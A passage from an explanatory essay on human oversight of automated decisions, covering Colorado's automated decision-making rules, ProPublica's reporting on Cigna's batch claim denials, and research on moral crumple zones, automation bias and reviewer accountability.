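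Businesses objected to an October draft that applied the presumption when the reviewer saw the output and the final decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. The rule would penalise accuracy, because a trained reviewer who independently reached the system's conclusion would trigger the presumption.

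A reviewer's agreement with a system doesn't prove that the system influenced them, since an accurate reviewer and an accurate system will usually agree. But a rejected applicant has almost no way to find out what the recruiter looked at, while the employer can keep records of it, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the employer. In the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the presumption depends on whether someone reviewed the output, not on whether they agreed with it.

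The law may also miss some systems that cause omission errors. The Colorado General Assembly's text excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for human review, without producing a score, recommendation or other inference that influences the decision. But a summary that leaves out an applicant's most relevant job could mislead a recruiter as badly as a wrong score.

If a covered system influences a rejection, the employer must explain the system's role to the applicant within 30 days. Applicants can also ask for a human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days. AI "may not assist" in that review. This rules out an AI that argues for the original decision. Depending on how the state interprets the rule, it could also rule out an AI that only retrieves the applicant's original documents, which is one of the more promising ways to help a reviewer.

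These explanations can give a false impression of how much the reviewer checked. The August draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required an accurate account of the system's role and a description of the human reviewer's role. Its sample notice for a student who received only half of their tuition said that a human reviewer had "verified the outcome". The student would reasonably assume that someone had compared the award with the family's bank statements, when the reviewer might only have judged that the figure looked reasonable.

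Staney reports that the rules aren't yet final, and that a court has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. It may therefore be some time before anyone knows how well the rules work. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations have 60 days to fix a violation.

### Denials in 1.2 seconds

The best-known dispute over fast reviews involves the US health insurer Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx had compared the treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. According to ProPublica, doctors then signed off on denying the mismatched claims in batches, without opening the patients' files.

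At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At one minute each, they would take 5,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 15 doctors over the two months.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx is a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures and doesn't use AI. It also said the review happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care. Patients can still get a bill they didn't expect.

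Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, including one based on insurance plans that left decisions about medical necessity to a medical director. The judge ruled only on whether the allegations, if true, could support a lawsuit.

PxDx matched codes against a list, so its recommendations didn't depend on thousands of inputs. A doctor could have understood the reason for a denial in seconds and opened the patient's file to check whether it made sense. If ProPublica's account is right, sign-off failed because of how the company organised the work, not because the system was too complex to check. A hospital could have the same problem with a system that reads 2,000 inputs, and reducing the number of inputs wouldn't solve it.

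### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that most people can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm as a result. A legislature worried about a flawed algorithm can approve it on condition that an official makes the final decision. That condition makes the algorithm look safe even if the official rarely catches its mistakes. When the algorithm hurts someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official.

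Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The hospital might get evidence that its oversight works from a trial with deliberately planted errors.

The harm Green describes depends on what would happen without the oversight rule. If a legislature would otherwise have rejected a bad system, the rule has made things worse by giving false reassurance. If an agency would have used the system anyway, even weak review may help, as it seems to have done with Michigan's fraud accusations. Green's proposal also has a drawback, because officials would go on making decisions unaided while their agency gathers evidence, and their error rate may be higher than the algorithm's.

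Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, also considers human oversight unreliable, but thinks the usual account focuses too narrowly on one person and one system. Professionals develop their judgement through contact with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. AI can weaken that judgement, because someone who already has an answer that looks certain on the screen has less reason to ask a colleague. If Banks is right, a law that specifies a reviewer's training and authority leaves out much of what makes a reviewer good. However, the essay doesn't test its theory.

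### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" and explains it in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The human operator nearest to an automated system can end up protecting the technology by taking the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame went to the operators, who were in a similar position to a physician whose screen displays another patient's kidney result.

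In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent complacency among its safety drivers.

The laws on AI and data described above place duties mainly on organisations, so a regulator would normally pursue the hospital or its supplier rather than the physician. But the physician can still face a malpractice claim or professional discipline. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the person overseeing it followed the instructions. An organisation could therefore write instructions that nobody has time to follow,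 then blame the reviewer for not following them.

A new EU directive on product liability limits how much blame a supplier can shift onto the reviewer. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if nobody proves fault, and a third party's mistake doesn't reduce what it owes the injured person. If a physician carelessly approved a recommendation from a defective system, the company that made the system would still be liable, although the physician could be liable as well.

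### What a named approver adds

Sign-off can be worth having even if it catches few errors, because it gives the people affected someone to question. In Michigan, an official who had to sign each fraud accusation would also have had to be ready to explain it. If the official couldn't explain it, the claimant would have had good grounds to challenge the accusation.

People who appeal can point out errors that the reviewer missed, because they know things about their own lives that aren't in the data. Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong and the reviewer corrects 20. If half of the remaining 30 people appeal and 80% of their appeals succeed, appeals correct 12 more errors. If only 5% appeal, they correct about one. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal its denials. Appeals also do little for a patient who doesn't know that a dose was wrong, or who finds out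 after it has done permanent damage.

But people can have a right of appeal without a physician signing off on each recommendation. The GDPR gives some people a right to human intervention after a fully automated decision, and a hospital could name one manager who answers for the whole system. That manager might be better placed than the physician to fix the software. However, a manager responsible for 14,400 recommendations a year couldn't explain why one patient got a particular drug. After 60 approvals that day, the physician who approved the drug might not remember why either, unless the hospital recorded what the physician had checked.

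A named approver also has a reason to be careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. What people are accountable for matters. If a hospital counts approvals every day but checks accuracy only after a patient is harmed, the physician has more reason to be fast than careful.

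It is fair to hold reviewers accountable only for errors they had a real chance to catch. If a physician approves penicillin for a patient whose allergy is on the screen, the physician should answer for it. If the system used another patient's kidney result and the screen gave no access to the original record, the hospital and its supplier should answer for the error, even if the physician clicked "approve".
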